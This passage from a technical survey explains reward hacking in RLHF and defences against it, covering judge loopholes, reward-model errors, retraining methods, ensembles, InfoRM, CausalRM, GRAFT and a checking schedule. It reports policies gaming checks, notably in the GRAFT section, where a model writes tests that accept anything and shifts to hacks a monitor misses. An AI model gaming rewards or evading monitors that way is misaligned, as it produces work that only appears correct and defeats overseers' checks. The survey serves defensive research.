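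*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested 14 such patterns on seven judges, using 471 mathematics problems. One small verifier accepted a single symbol on 63% of the problems and a stock phrase on 61%. The model it was fine-tuned from accepted them on only 13% and 37%, although that model was less accurate on ordinary answers (93.3%, compared with 97.9% for the verifier). Measuring accuracy on ordinary answers therefore did not reveal the weakness. A judge also does not need to be large to resist these patterns. The smallest of the seven, with half a billion parameters, accepted none of them on more than 0.4% of the problems.

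### Inspecting scores and internal representations

A developer can score every possible one-token reply to a question, as Christian and colleagues did to compare reward models built on Llama and Gemma. This can reveal leanings that nobody thought to test for. But it covers only one-token replies, and a longer text can score very high even though its opening scores low, as the gibberish results show.

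In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) used a reward model's internal representations to locate and correct errors. They first built a test set, RewardHackBench, with 1,203 pairs of good and "hacked" answers in 13 categories. For 784 pairs, two lawyers wrote or revised questions and good answers about law, policy and compliance. GPT-5-mini then introduced one fault into each answer, such as an unsupported authority or a missing caveat, while keeping its length and structure. Law students reviewed the results. The other 419 pairs came from an existing benchmark.

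Eight scalar reward models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, scored the good answer higher in 68% to 84% of the test pairs overall. Results were much worse in some categories. When the bad answer's fault was a missing caveat, one 3-billion-parameter model scored the good answer higher only 21% of the time.

HARVE leaves the representation h of the text unchanged and edits only w, the linear head in r = w · h:

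1. For each of the model's three or four worst professional categories, find the training pairs in which it prefers the hacked answer.
2. Subtract the good answer's representation from the hacked answer's, and average the differences to get one direction per category.
3. Remove the part of w that lies along these directions.

In symbols, the new head is

w_new = w − α·P·w

where P projects onto the space that the directions span and α sets the strength of the edit.

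Suppose h has just two entries, correctness and confident tone, and w = (2, 1). A correct, cautious answer with h = (1, 0) scores 2, and a wrong, confident one with h = (0, 3) scores 3. Subtracting the correct answer's h from the wrong one's gives (−1, 3). With α = 1, the edit changes w to (2.1, 0.7), and both answers score 2.1. With α = 1.25, w becomes (2.125, 0.625), and the correct answer scores about 2.1 while the wrong one scores about 1.9. In general, the edit multiplies the average score gap on the pairs used in step 2 by 1 − α, so only an α above 1 reverses the average preference. Liu, Bo and colleagues chose values of α ranging from 1.1 to 2.5.

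HARVE raised the average share of good answers preferred in the targeted categories from 62% to 86%. Fine-tuning on the same training examples, mixed with general preference data, raised it to only 70%. In the other categories, HARVE raised the average from 80% to 81%, though three models' scores fell by up to 1.9 points. Average accuracy on RM-Bench's hard comparisons rose from 56% to 62%, but one model's accuracy fell seven points on code and another's fell seven points on mathematics. The RM-Bench average may also overstate the improvement, because the researchers considered RM-Bench results when choosing α. They did not report accuracy on RM-Bench's easy or normal comparisons, so the effect on ordinary pairs is unclear. They also did not train a policy with any of the edited models.

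To investigate what the directions represent, they also estimated a "style" direction by comparing the representations of long and short good answers. It overlapped moderately with the hacking directions. Removing style alone lowered the share of good answers preferred in the targeted categories by 0.8 points on average. Removing only the non-style part of each hacking direction raised it by 5.3 points, and removing the whole direction raised it by 16.7. A developer who corrects only for length and polish would therefore leave much of the problem unfixed.

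### Retraining on the errors

The more common remedy is to train a new reward model on what the search found. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) present REFORM, which uses the reward model to find its own failures. To find good answers that score too low, REFORM takes the five most likely next tokens at each step from a policy that writes good answers. It chooses among them by how much each lowers the reward, with an extra term to keep the text fluent. To find bad answers that score too high, it uses a policy trained on reversed preferences and favours tokens that raise the reward.

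REFORM applies this search to the 5% of training pairs that the reward model fits best. It keeps a new answer only if the reward model ranks it on the wrong side of the original pair, then adds it to the data with the correct label. The label comes from the policy that generated the answer, so no person has to check it. These additions enlarge the dataset by about 10%. Pathmanathan and Huang trained a new reward model on the full dataset because fine-tuning the old one on the failures alone cut its accuracy on ordinary pairs from 68.8% to 51.5%, close to guessing.

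Other researchers trained reward models against such errors in different ways. Wu and colleagues penalised differences between the scores of a completion and its paraphrase. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 training pairs in which an attack was the rejected completion, and repeated the search and retraining once. Tamber and colleagues combined several kinds of small edit with inserted irrelevant sentences, and penalised any rise in score that an edit caused.

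| Method | Effect on the errors | Ordinary accuracy | Use in policy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase penalty (Wu and colleagues) | loss from rewording chat pairs: 15.3 → 7.9 points | down 1.7 to 5.7 points | best-of-64, fine-tuning on its picks |
| Adv-RM | same attack fails after two rounds | 83.3% → 84.0% | reinforcement learning |
| Combined edits (Tamber and colleagues) | success of simple edits: 93% → 63% | 63.3% → 62.9% | reinforcement learning |
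| REFORM | robustness up 35–45% on average | 68.8% → 67.0% and 63.3% → 62.7% | best-of-16, PPO, DPO |
| HARVE | good answers preferred: 62% → 86% | measured only on hard pairs | none |

REFORM's accuracy losses could be due to chance, since each test set had only 512 pairs. Its robustness test lengthened answers, repeated or misspelled harmful words, or put those words in capitals. Results were slightly worse for capitals. Gemini judged answers from policies trained with the new reward model to be slightly less harmful. However, the PPO runs used early stopping, so they do not show whether REFORM delays over-optimisation.

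A reward model can also become robust to one attack and remain open to another. Wu and colleagues found that training on paraphrases made reward models more robust to most of the other changes they tested. Tamber and colleagues found that it barely slowed searches that tried new edits until one worked. Their combined training made most attacks harder, but plausible word substitutions still succeeded 97% of the time. Adding more attacks to the training data does not always help. Bukharin and colleagues got worse policies when they added many more than 1,000 pairs, perhaps because the attacks were too similar.

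### Whether a policy would reach these errors

The main objection to these tests is that a policy in training may never write the text they find. The policy writes fluently at the start, learns only from completions it samples, and is usually trained with a KL penalty that discourages it from moving away from its starting point. The attacker that found the gibberish also learned from its own samples, but remapping turned its fluent writing into nonsense from the start, and it was trained without a KL penalty.

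A rough calculation shows how much protection the penalty could give. Suppose the reference policy assigns the gibberish a log-probability of −1 nat per token, which is high for nonsense. At 2,048 tokens, the total is −2,048. The gibberish scores about 26 points more than GPT-5's answers, so the exact solution to the RLHF objective raises its log-probability relative to those answers by 26/β. At β = 0.1, that is 260 nats, far too little to offset the −2,048. The gibberish would dominate only if β were below about 0.013. Some training runs use penalties that weak, or none at all, but the policy would still have to find the gibberish by sampling.

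Bukharin and colleagues tested whether ordinary training leads a policy to the errors their attacker found. They trained a policy for three times as many steps as it took to get the best result, as judged by a gold reward model. By a strict criterion, only 1.3% of the policy's answers to new prompts were successful attacks, compared with 100% for Adv-RM. The over-optimised policy often wrote good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting.

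REFORM depends on the same argument. It teaches a reward model to prefer a safe answer full of spelling mistakes to a harmful answer. Pathmanathan and Huang argue that this will not teach the policy to make spelling mistakes if its starting model does not make them.

Yet correcting these remote errors improved policy training. With reward models retrained on Adv-RM's attacks, policies stayed better than their starting model for two to three times as many steps, as judged by language models. Peak quality rose only slightly, and the whole process took three times as much computing time. Policies trained with Tamber and colleagues' robust reward models drifted less from the reference policy. They won about 46% of comparisons against policies trained with the ordinary reward model and lost 39% to 43%. This held even for a robust reward model that fitted ordinary preference data slightly worse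 than the original. Correcting extreme errors may help because they share a cause with the milder ones that policies do reach, but neither experiment tested this.

Lyu and colleagues tested directly whether a probe can predict hacking. A policy can learn a trick only if it sometimes produces it and the judge rewards it. They therefore multiplied how often the starting policy wrote each pattern, p, by how often the judge accepted it, a, and called the product exposure. With N completions per training step, the expected number of rewarded tricks per step is

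N × p × a

The runs used N = 256 responses per step. If a policy writes one pattern in 1% of its responses and the judge wrongly accepts it 90% of the time, the policy gets about 2.3 undeserved rewards per step from that pattern. If it writes another pattern in 3% of its responses and the judge wrongly accepts it 40% of the time, it gets about 3.1. The policy will therefore probably exploit the second pattern first, even though the judge is less likely to accept it.

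The 36 main runs trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO, using the judge's verdict as the only reward. The policy hardly ever wrote the patterns by itself, so all but three control runs began by fine-tuning it on data that contained them. The policy exploited at least one pattern in 12 runs. Six further runs added only two patterns, chosen so that exposure and one of the simpler predictors gave different predictions.

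| Predictor recorded before training | First exploit named correctly, main runs | First exploit named correctly, two-pattern runs |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 6 of 6 |
| Judge's acceptance rate alone | 6 of 12 | 2 of 6 |
| Policy's frequency alone | 2 of 12 | 4 of 6 |

Probing the judge alone is therefore a poor way to predict which flaw a policy will exploit first. The prompts also matter, because exploitation occurred only on difficult problems. On these problems, a trick that the judge accepts is often the only rewarded response in its group, so GRPO reinforces it strongly. Exposure predicts only the first exploit. In several runs, another pattern that the judge accepted more often than the first later joined or replaced it, so a developer who blocks one trick has to measure the others again.

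The control runs support the objection, at least on a small scale. Without the added patterns, the policy exploited nothing in 300 steps. Before fine-tuning, only 19 of its 174,760 sampled responses matched any of the 14 patterns. Even if the judge accepted every match, that rate would yield fewer than 0.03 rewards per step. In the main runs, each exploited pattern had earned at least 234 rewards before exploitation became measurable. At 0.03 per step, earning 234 rewards would take about 7,800 steps. Larger batches or training data that already contains the pattern would reduce the number of steps needed, and longer runs would give the policy more time to reach it.

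These predictions concern judges that accept or reject an answer. None of these studies tested whether rewording or search results can predict which of several scalar reward models a policy will exploit soonest. Measuring exposure also requires a list of patterns, which an automated search could supply. Lyu and colleagues used 4,000 completions, about 5% of the number in one training run, to estimate how often the policy wrote each pattern. If a pattern never appears in a sample of that size, its true rate is probably below 0.08%, or about 0.2 completions per step. In their main runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.9 led to measurable exploitation.

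## Limiting and detecting over-optimisation during policy training

Searching a reward model for errors before training will miss some of them, so developers also need safeguards while the policy trains. These can restrict how far the policy moves, change the reward it receives, or change what it learns from hacks that a monitor has caught. Developers also need a way to notice when quality stops improving, because the training reward usually keeps rising even then.

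### Limits on the policy

Most RLHF implementations in 2026 use a KL penalty, according to Lambert, while many other ways of restraining the policy have appeared in one generation of a model and vanished in the next. The training program estimates the divergence from the completions the policy writes, by comparing the probability of every token under the two models:

penalised reward = r(x, y) − β · Σₜ [log π(yₜ) − log π_ref(yₜ)]

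Suppose the tokens of a 200-token completion have log-probabilities that are on average 0.05 nats higher under the policy than under the reference policy. The differences sum to 10 nats, so at β = 0.05 the completion loses 0.5 points of reward. A 400-token completion with the same average difference per token loses 1 point.

This penalty is largest for text that the reference policy would rarely produce, but it does less to preserve variety. If the reference policy produces two kinds of answer equally often and the trained policy stops producing one of them, the divergence is only log 2, or about 0.7 nats.

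Early stopping means keeping an earlier checkpoint. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had much the same effect, but neither method identifies the best checkpoint, so developers have to choose one using other evidence. Lambert reports that the team behind the open model Olmo 3 preferred a final checkpoint with better mathematics, coding and reasoning scores to checkpoints that language-model judges rated highest for chat.

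Amazon's Rufus-Air recipe also limits how long the policy trains on a learned reward. Chang and colleagues ran RLHF as the last of eight stages and released the checkpoint from iteration 29. They trained with GRPO, using scores from the 8-billion-parameter, Qwen-based Skywork-Reward-V2 model. Earlier stages had made the answers longer without making them much more useful, so the researchers added a linear length penalty. It lowers an overlong answer's score if the raw score is positive and leaves negative scores unchanged. With a penalty of one point per 100 tokens beyond 400, for example, a 600-token answer that scored 5 would drop to 3, while one that scored −1 would keep that score.

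The choice of prompts also affected training. Using all the prompts in Anthropic's public preference data damaged coding and instruction following, so the team removed examples with missing or degenerate replies, which left 75,815 prompts. The reward model had difficulty consistently scoring prompts from HelpSteer3, a more varied dataset. The reward rose slowly, while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. The team also excluded prompts with complex constraints and agent tasks because the reward model could not score them reliably.

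| Benchmark | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts | 83.1 | 89.1 |
| Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | 38.6 | 53.0 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 80.0 | 80.7 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 85.0 | 83.8 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| BrowseComp (web search) | 37.2 | 37.1 |
| HLE-Verified (expert questions) | 51.1 | 51.1 |
| Seal-0 (web search) | 54.0 | 51.4 |

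The policy became much better at open-ended requests and lost little elsewhere. But these figures come from one run, so they do not separate the effects of the late start, the early checkpoint, the length penalty and the choice of prompts.

### Combining several reward models

An ensemble scores each completion with k reward models and combines the scores into one reward. Developers can take the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement:

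reward = mean(r₁, …, r_k) − λ · variance(r₁, …, r_k)

In the earlier padding example, the reference policy pads 0.1% of its answers, and the reward model scores padded answers 5 points too high. With β = 0.5, the optimal policy pads about 96% of its answers. If a developer adds two reward models that score padding correctly, averaging the three scores reduces the error to 1.7 points, and the optimal policy pads only 2.7% of its answers. Using the lowest of the three scores removes the error, and the share stays at 0.1%. Neither method helps if all three models overrate padding by 5 points.

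Taking the minimum score across an ensemble of reward models has a problem that taking the mean does not. Training on comparisons does not determine the constant that a reward model adds to all its scores for a prompt. If one model's constant is much lower than the others', that model supplies the minimum for every completion, and the ensemble gives the same scores as that model alone. Developers can avoid this by choosing a reference answer for the prompt and subtracting each model's score for it from that model's other scores before taking the minimum.

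An ensemble of k models also needs k times as much computation to score a completion. Weight averaging avoids this cost by averaging the parameters of several reward models to produce a single one:

w_average = (w₁ + … + w_k) / k

The models must have the same architecture and, in practice, must also start from the same pretrained weights. Reward models with the same pretraining are more likely to make the same errors.

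### Bounding the reward

A length penalty corrects one known bias. A bounded reward limits the effect of any large error, including ones that nobody has identified. One way to set a bound is to compare each completion with a reference answer to the same prompt and apply the sigmoid function:

bounded reward = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref))

Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is the predicted probability that the completion beats the reference answer. A completion that scores 2 points above the reference gets a reward of 0.88, and one that scores 5 points above it gets 0.993. Zhang, Huo and colleagues found gibberish that scored up to 26 points more than GPT-5's average answer. With such an answer as the reference, the gibberish would get a reward just under 1, which is almost no more than a completion with a 5-point lead would get.

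Bounding the reward also rules out the "catastrophic Goodhart" that Kwa and colleagues described, in which a policy earns unlimited reward with almost no KL divergence. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, a policy can raise its average reward by at most √(KL/2). A divergence of 0.02 nats allows a gain of at most 0.1.

But the bound does not correct the ranking, so the reward model would still score a padded answer higher, and a small enough β would still make the policy pad. Bounding also reduces reward variance once the policy's answers usually beat the reference, because their rewards all fall just below 1. The developer then needs a better reference answer, or the policy will learn slowly. These calculations cover only the bound's effect on the scores and do not measure how much it improves a trained policy.

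### Filtering out irrelevant features

Other methods change how the reward model represents a completion. In InfoRM, which Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, describe, the network summarises each completion as a short list of random numbers and computes the score from that list. Training penalises the list for carrying information about the completion:

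loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) + λ · (KL_chosen + KL_rejected)

Each KL term measures how far the distribution of the list is from standard normal noise. For an entry with mean m and standard deviation s, it is

½ · (m² + s² − 1 − log s²)

An entry that is always standard noise has m = 0 and s = 1, so it carries no information about the completion and its penalty is zero. An entry with m = 2 and s = 0.5 has a penalty of 2.3, which adds 0.23 to the loss at λ = 0.1. The network therefore keeps a feature only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty.

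This removes features that do not help predict the labels. It may keep length if labellers favour long answers, because length then helps predict their choices.

Miao and colleagues also replace the ordinary KL penalty with one based on these lists. They take answers from the policy as it was before RLHF and compute the average list, μ, and its covariance matrix, Σ. For a new completion with list s, they subtract from the reward a multiple of

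D = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ))

This is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual the list is, given how much each entry normally varies and which entries vary together. The policy can then change its wording freely as long as the reward model's summary of the answer stays within the usual range.

They tested these methods on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using PPO and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. GPT-4 compared the policies' responses, seeing each pair in both orders. The table shows the share of comparisons that InfoRM's policy won minus the share it lost, averaged over the four models. A lower value means the alternative did better.

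| Alternative | InfoRM's lead, helpfulness | InfoRM's lead, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 47 points | 60 points |
| Standard, with KL penalty | 54 points | 0 points |
| Ensemble, mean | 21 points | 33 points |
| Ensemble, minimum | 27 points | 35 points |
| Ensemble, mean minus disagreement | 26 points | 38 points |
| Averaged weights | 41 points | 44 points |

Ensembles were clearly better than a single standard reward model, and taking the minimum of their scores was no better than taking the mean. Weight averaging helped less. The KL penalty's effect varied the most between types of prompt. It made the standard reward model as good as InfoRM on harmlessness prompts, where hacking was worst, but brought no average improvement on helpfulness prompts, perhaps because it held the policy too close to its starting point. A weaker penalty might have worked better overall.

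InfoRM worked best with its distance penalty. With the penalty, it led plain InfoRM by 6 points on helpfulness and 21 on harmlessness, and it led InfoRM with an ordinary KL penalty by 40 points on helpfulness and 5.5 on harmlessness. All these results depend on GPT-4's judgement, so a bias that GPT-4 shares with the reward models would not show up.

### Conflicting results for InfoRM

In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) later got a very different result when they compared InfoRM with their own related method, CausalRM, on mathematics and dialogue. CausalRM splits the summary of a completion into two lists and computes the score from only one of them. A second scoring head is trained to predict people's preferences from the other list, while the network is trained to make that head fail. A further training term requires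 the two lists together to preserve the original representation.

The researchers trained reward models on correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems, then used each to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B with PPO. GoalRM, another method in the comparison, trains the representation to separate good solutions from bad ones.

| Reward model | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Policy on GSM8K and MATH | Policy on five other tests |
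|---|---|---|---|
| None (before RLHF) | – | 66.9% | 80.0% |
| Standard | 67.9% | 67.8% | 83.1% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 48.0% | 49.9% |
| GoalRM | 68.3% | 72.5% | 88.5% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 74.0% | 89.6% |

InfoRM's accuracy was less than two points below the standard reward model's, yet the policy trained with it collapsed. As training went on, the predicted reward diverged sharply from the share of correct answers. Yang and colleagues found that the policy often wrote truncated solutions without the required box for the final answer, so the marking program could not read a result. Much of the fall in correct answers may therefore reflect missing answers rather than worse reasoning, but the reward model still failed to mark those solutions down as it should have.

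Differences between the two groups' setups could explain the conflict. Miao and colleagues trained general chat models and had GPT-4 judge the answers, which did not need to be boxed. Yang and colleagues trained a mathematics model and had a program check the final answer. They ran InfoRM with its recommended settings, including a coefficient of 0.1 on the information penalty, while CausalRM's coefficients were 0.001. A strong penalty chosen for chat may have discarded the details that distinguish a complete solution from a truncated one. Yang and colleagues' description of InfoRM includes the information penalty but not the distance penalty.

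On dialogue, their results agree better with the earlier ones. CausalRM's policy beat the standard reward model's by 54.8% to 12.1% on held-out prompts, with the rest tied, and beat InfoRM's by 45.5% to 16.9%. The narrower margin over InfoRM suggests that InfoRM did improve on the standard reward model for dialogue.

CausalRM was also less sensitive to irrelevant features. In one test, the researchers added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the chosen replies in the training data and 20% of the rejected ones. On similarly altered test data, the standard reward model's accuracy was 11.4 points lower than without the phrase. The drop was 4.0 points for InfoRM and 1.7 points for CausalRM.

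Despite its name, CausalRM's training objective cannot guarantee that the score depends only on good reasons for a preference. The objective removes anything that predicts preferences from the unused list, so if length predicts the labels, length can still enter the list that determines the score. The test with the added phrase is encouraging, but a developer would have to repeat it for each bias of interest.

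### Confining what the policy learns from detected hacks

Developers often run a monitor, such as a keyword search or a language model, to detect reward hacking during training. If they lower the reward for the hacks it detects, the monitor becomes part of the reward, and the policy may learn hacks that the monitor misses.

GRAFT, which Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, introduced in October 2026, uses the monitor differently:

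1. Freeze the original model and add two small sets of new parameters, a "retain" adapter and a "forget" adapter.
2. Generate completions with both adapters switched on, and give each one its ordinary reward even if the monitor flags it.
3. Use unflagged completions to update both adapters. Use flagged ones to update only the forget adapter, at double strength.
4. In parallel, train the retain adapter alone on a similar task that offers no chance to cheat.
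5. After training, delete the forget adapter.

They tested this on Qwen3-8B with an arithmetic game, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model returned a solution and the code that tested it, and earned full reward if the two agreed. It could cheat by writing a test that accepts anything, removing the rule that each number be used once, or substituting an easier problem. The monitor detected only the tests that accept anything.

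When the researchers penalised flagged completions, the policy stopped writing such tests but removed the rule in about 26% of its attempts. A developer who relied on the monitor would have seen no cheating. With GRAFT, the policy wrote worthless tests in up to 38% of attempts during training, but deleting the forget adapter cut all kinds of cheating to nearly zero. On a version of the game with no way to cheat, the final policy's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's. When the researchers updated both adapters on every completion and then deleted one, the policy still cheated in about 22% of attempts, so the routing was responsible for the larger reduction under GRAFT.

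Ward and colleagues suggest that the policy never needed to discover the undetected hacks because the detected hack already earned full reward. That explanation does not cover all their experiments. In some, much smaller models did produce undetected hacks during training.

They also trained Qwen3-32B on recorded attempts at coding tasks. Half of the attempts involved cheating, and only a fifth of those were labelled. When a prompt told the models to cheat, the GRAFT-trained model cheated on none of 99 test tasks, compared with about 30% for a model trained on data with all the cheating removed. Without that prompt, most methods produced little cheating and GRAFT had no clear advantage.

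GRAFT can fail if the policy ends up writing only hacks, because training then has no good completions to reinforce. It can also store useful skills in the forget adapter and lose them when the developer deletes that adapter. Leaving out step 4 cut performance to near zero on two of six toy tasks. Deleting the adapter also will not remove undetected hacks that have little in common with the detected ones.

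The evidence is also limited in scale. The reinforcement learning experiments used models of up to 8 billion parameters, single-turn tasks and rewards computed by programs. The 32-billion-parameter test used supervised training, with one run per method. Hu, Ward and colleagues stress in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (2026) that they tested only small models and simple monitors. They also chose tasks on which penalties were known to fail. A variant in *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* needs no labelled hacks but suppressed only about 63% of the hacking.

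### What reward and KL curves can hide

The reward curve rises smoothly both when answers improve and when the policy finds an error in the reward model. Testing on new prompts does not distinguish the two cases if the same reward model scores them. Chang and colleagues plotted the reward on held-out Arena-Hard prompts every five steps, using the same Skywork model used to train the policy. Their evidence of real improvement came from Arena-Hard's own judge, a different language model.

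The KL curve shows how far the policy has moved from the reference model, but not where quality peaks, which may be at 7 nats with one reward model and 20 with another. Average KL can also stay small while responses to a few kinds of prompt get much worse. A sudden jump in KL is worth investigating, but quality can also fall while the curve stays smooth.

InfoRM offers another signal, the share of completions that are outliers. Miao and colleagues count a completion as an outlier if fewer than 1% of ordinary answers should have a larger distance D. The share of outliers stayed low early in training, then rose sharply as hacked answers appeared. This worked with InfoRM's internal representation but not with a standard reward model's. Because D measures how unusual an answer is rather than how good it is, the signal could miss a hack that resembles ordinary answers or flag a good answer of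 a new kind.

### Independent checks

A separate reward model, trained on different comparisons, can reveal errors specific to the one used in training. If the training reward keeps rising after the separate model's score has stopped, the policy is probably exploiting such an error. The check takes little enough compute to run often. It works better if the two models also differ in their pretraining, but both can still over-reward long or flattering answers. The separate model's scores must stay out of the reward, because training the policy on them would make the separate model as exploitable as the original.

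Human comparisons can catch errors that all the reward models share. Evaluators should see the two answers in random order, without knowing which checkpoint wrote which. The margin of error on a win rate is about 10 percentage points with 100 comparisons and about 5 with 400. Quick judgements can repeat the mistakes in the original labels, as OpenAI found when users liked the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Some comparisons should therefore go to experts with enough time to check facts or run code.

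Task evaluations, such as mathematics problems with known answers, show whether the policy is losing abilities that the reward does not measure. Scores vary between repeated tests of the same model, so a developer needs to know how large a change is meaningful. Lambert gives standard deviations from the development of Olmo 3. Two scores from the same model differ by more than 2√2 standard deviations only about 5% of the time.

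| Test | Standard deviation | Change worth investigating |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 1.48 | 4.2 points |
| IFEval (instructions) | 0.88 | 2.5 points |
| AIME 2024, average of 32 attempts | 0.54 | 1.5 points |
| MATH | 0.25 | 0.7 points |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.22 | 0.6 points |

By this standard, Rufus-Air's fall of 1.25 points on AIME 2024 could easily be noise. A developer who runs ten such tests has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, so it makes sense to repeat a test before acting on its result. Lambert says that a much larger fall, of 10 to 20 points on a normally stable test, usually means something in the training setup is broken.

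### A checking schedule for one run

Suppose a developer plans to train a policy for up to 400 updates. Before starting, the developer sets aside 500 prompts, trains a separate reward model and records the starting policy's results on every test.

| When | Check | What triggers an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Every update | reward, KL divergence, answer length, missing or truncated answers | a sudden jump |
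| Every 50 updates | separate reward model on the 500 prompts | a fall of more than 0.09 from its best score |
| Every 50 updates | task evaluations | a fall beyond the test's normal variation, confirmed by a repeat |
| Every 50 updates | reading 20 random answers and the 20 with the highest reward | a trick or a repeated pattern |
| Every 100 updates, or after an alarm | 400 blind human comparisons with the last checkpoint that people approved | the newer checkpoint wins 50% or less |

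The threshold of 0.09 is two standard errors, assuming that the change in score varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 1.

The run stops when the newer checkpoint wins no more than half of the human comparisons against the older one. If its true win rate is 55%, the chance of stopping by mistake is about 2%. If it is no better than the older checkpoint, each round of comparisons has about a 50% chance of stopping the run, but stopping then loses little because further training is not helping. Scheduled comparisons take place even without an alarm, in case the separate reward model has the same bias as the main one.

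An invented run might look like this, with both rewards measured as gains over the starting policy:

| Update | Training reward | KL (nats) | Separate reward model | IFEval | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 85.0 | – |
| 50 | 0.7 | 3 | 0.60 | 85.4 | – |
| 100 | 1.2 | 7 | 0.90 | 84.8 | wins 63% against update 0 |
| 150 | 1.6 | 12 | 0.97 | 84.1 | – |
| 200 | 1.9 | 18 | 0.86 | 82.2 | wins 44% against update 100 |

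The training reward and KL divergence rise steadily throughout. At update 200, the separate reward model's score has fallen by 0.11 and IFEval is 2.8 points below its starting value, and both drops trigger an alarm. People also prefer the checkpoint from update 100, and the developer stops the run.

The checkpoint from update 150 could still be the best, so the developer pays for another 400 comparisons between it and the checkpoint from update 100. The later checkpoint wins 52% of them, which is within the margin of error, so the developer keeps the earlier one, which has drifted less from the reference policy. At the $0.10 to $0.70 per label that Skywork's team paid, all 1,200 comparisons would cost between $120 and $840. Because these comparisons helped to choose the checkpoint, the developer tests it again on new prompts before release.
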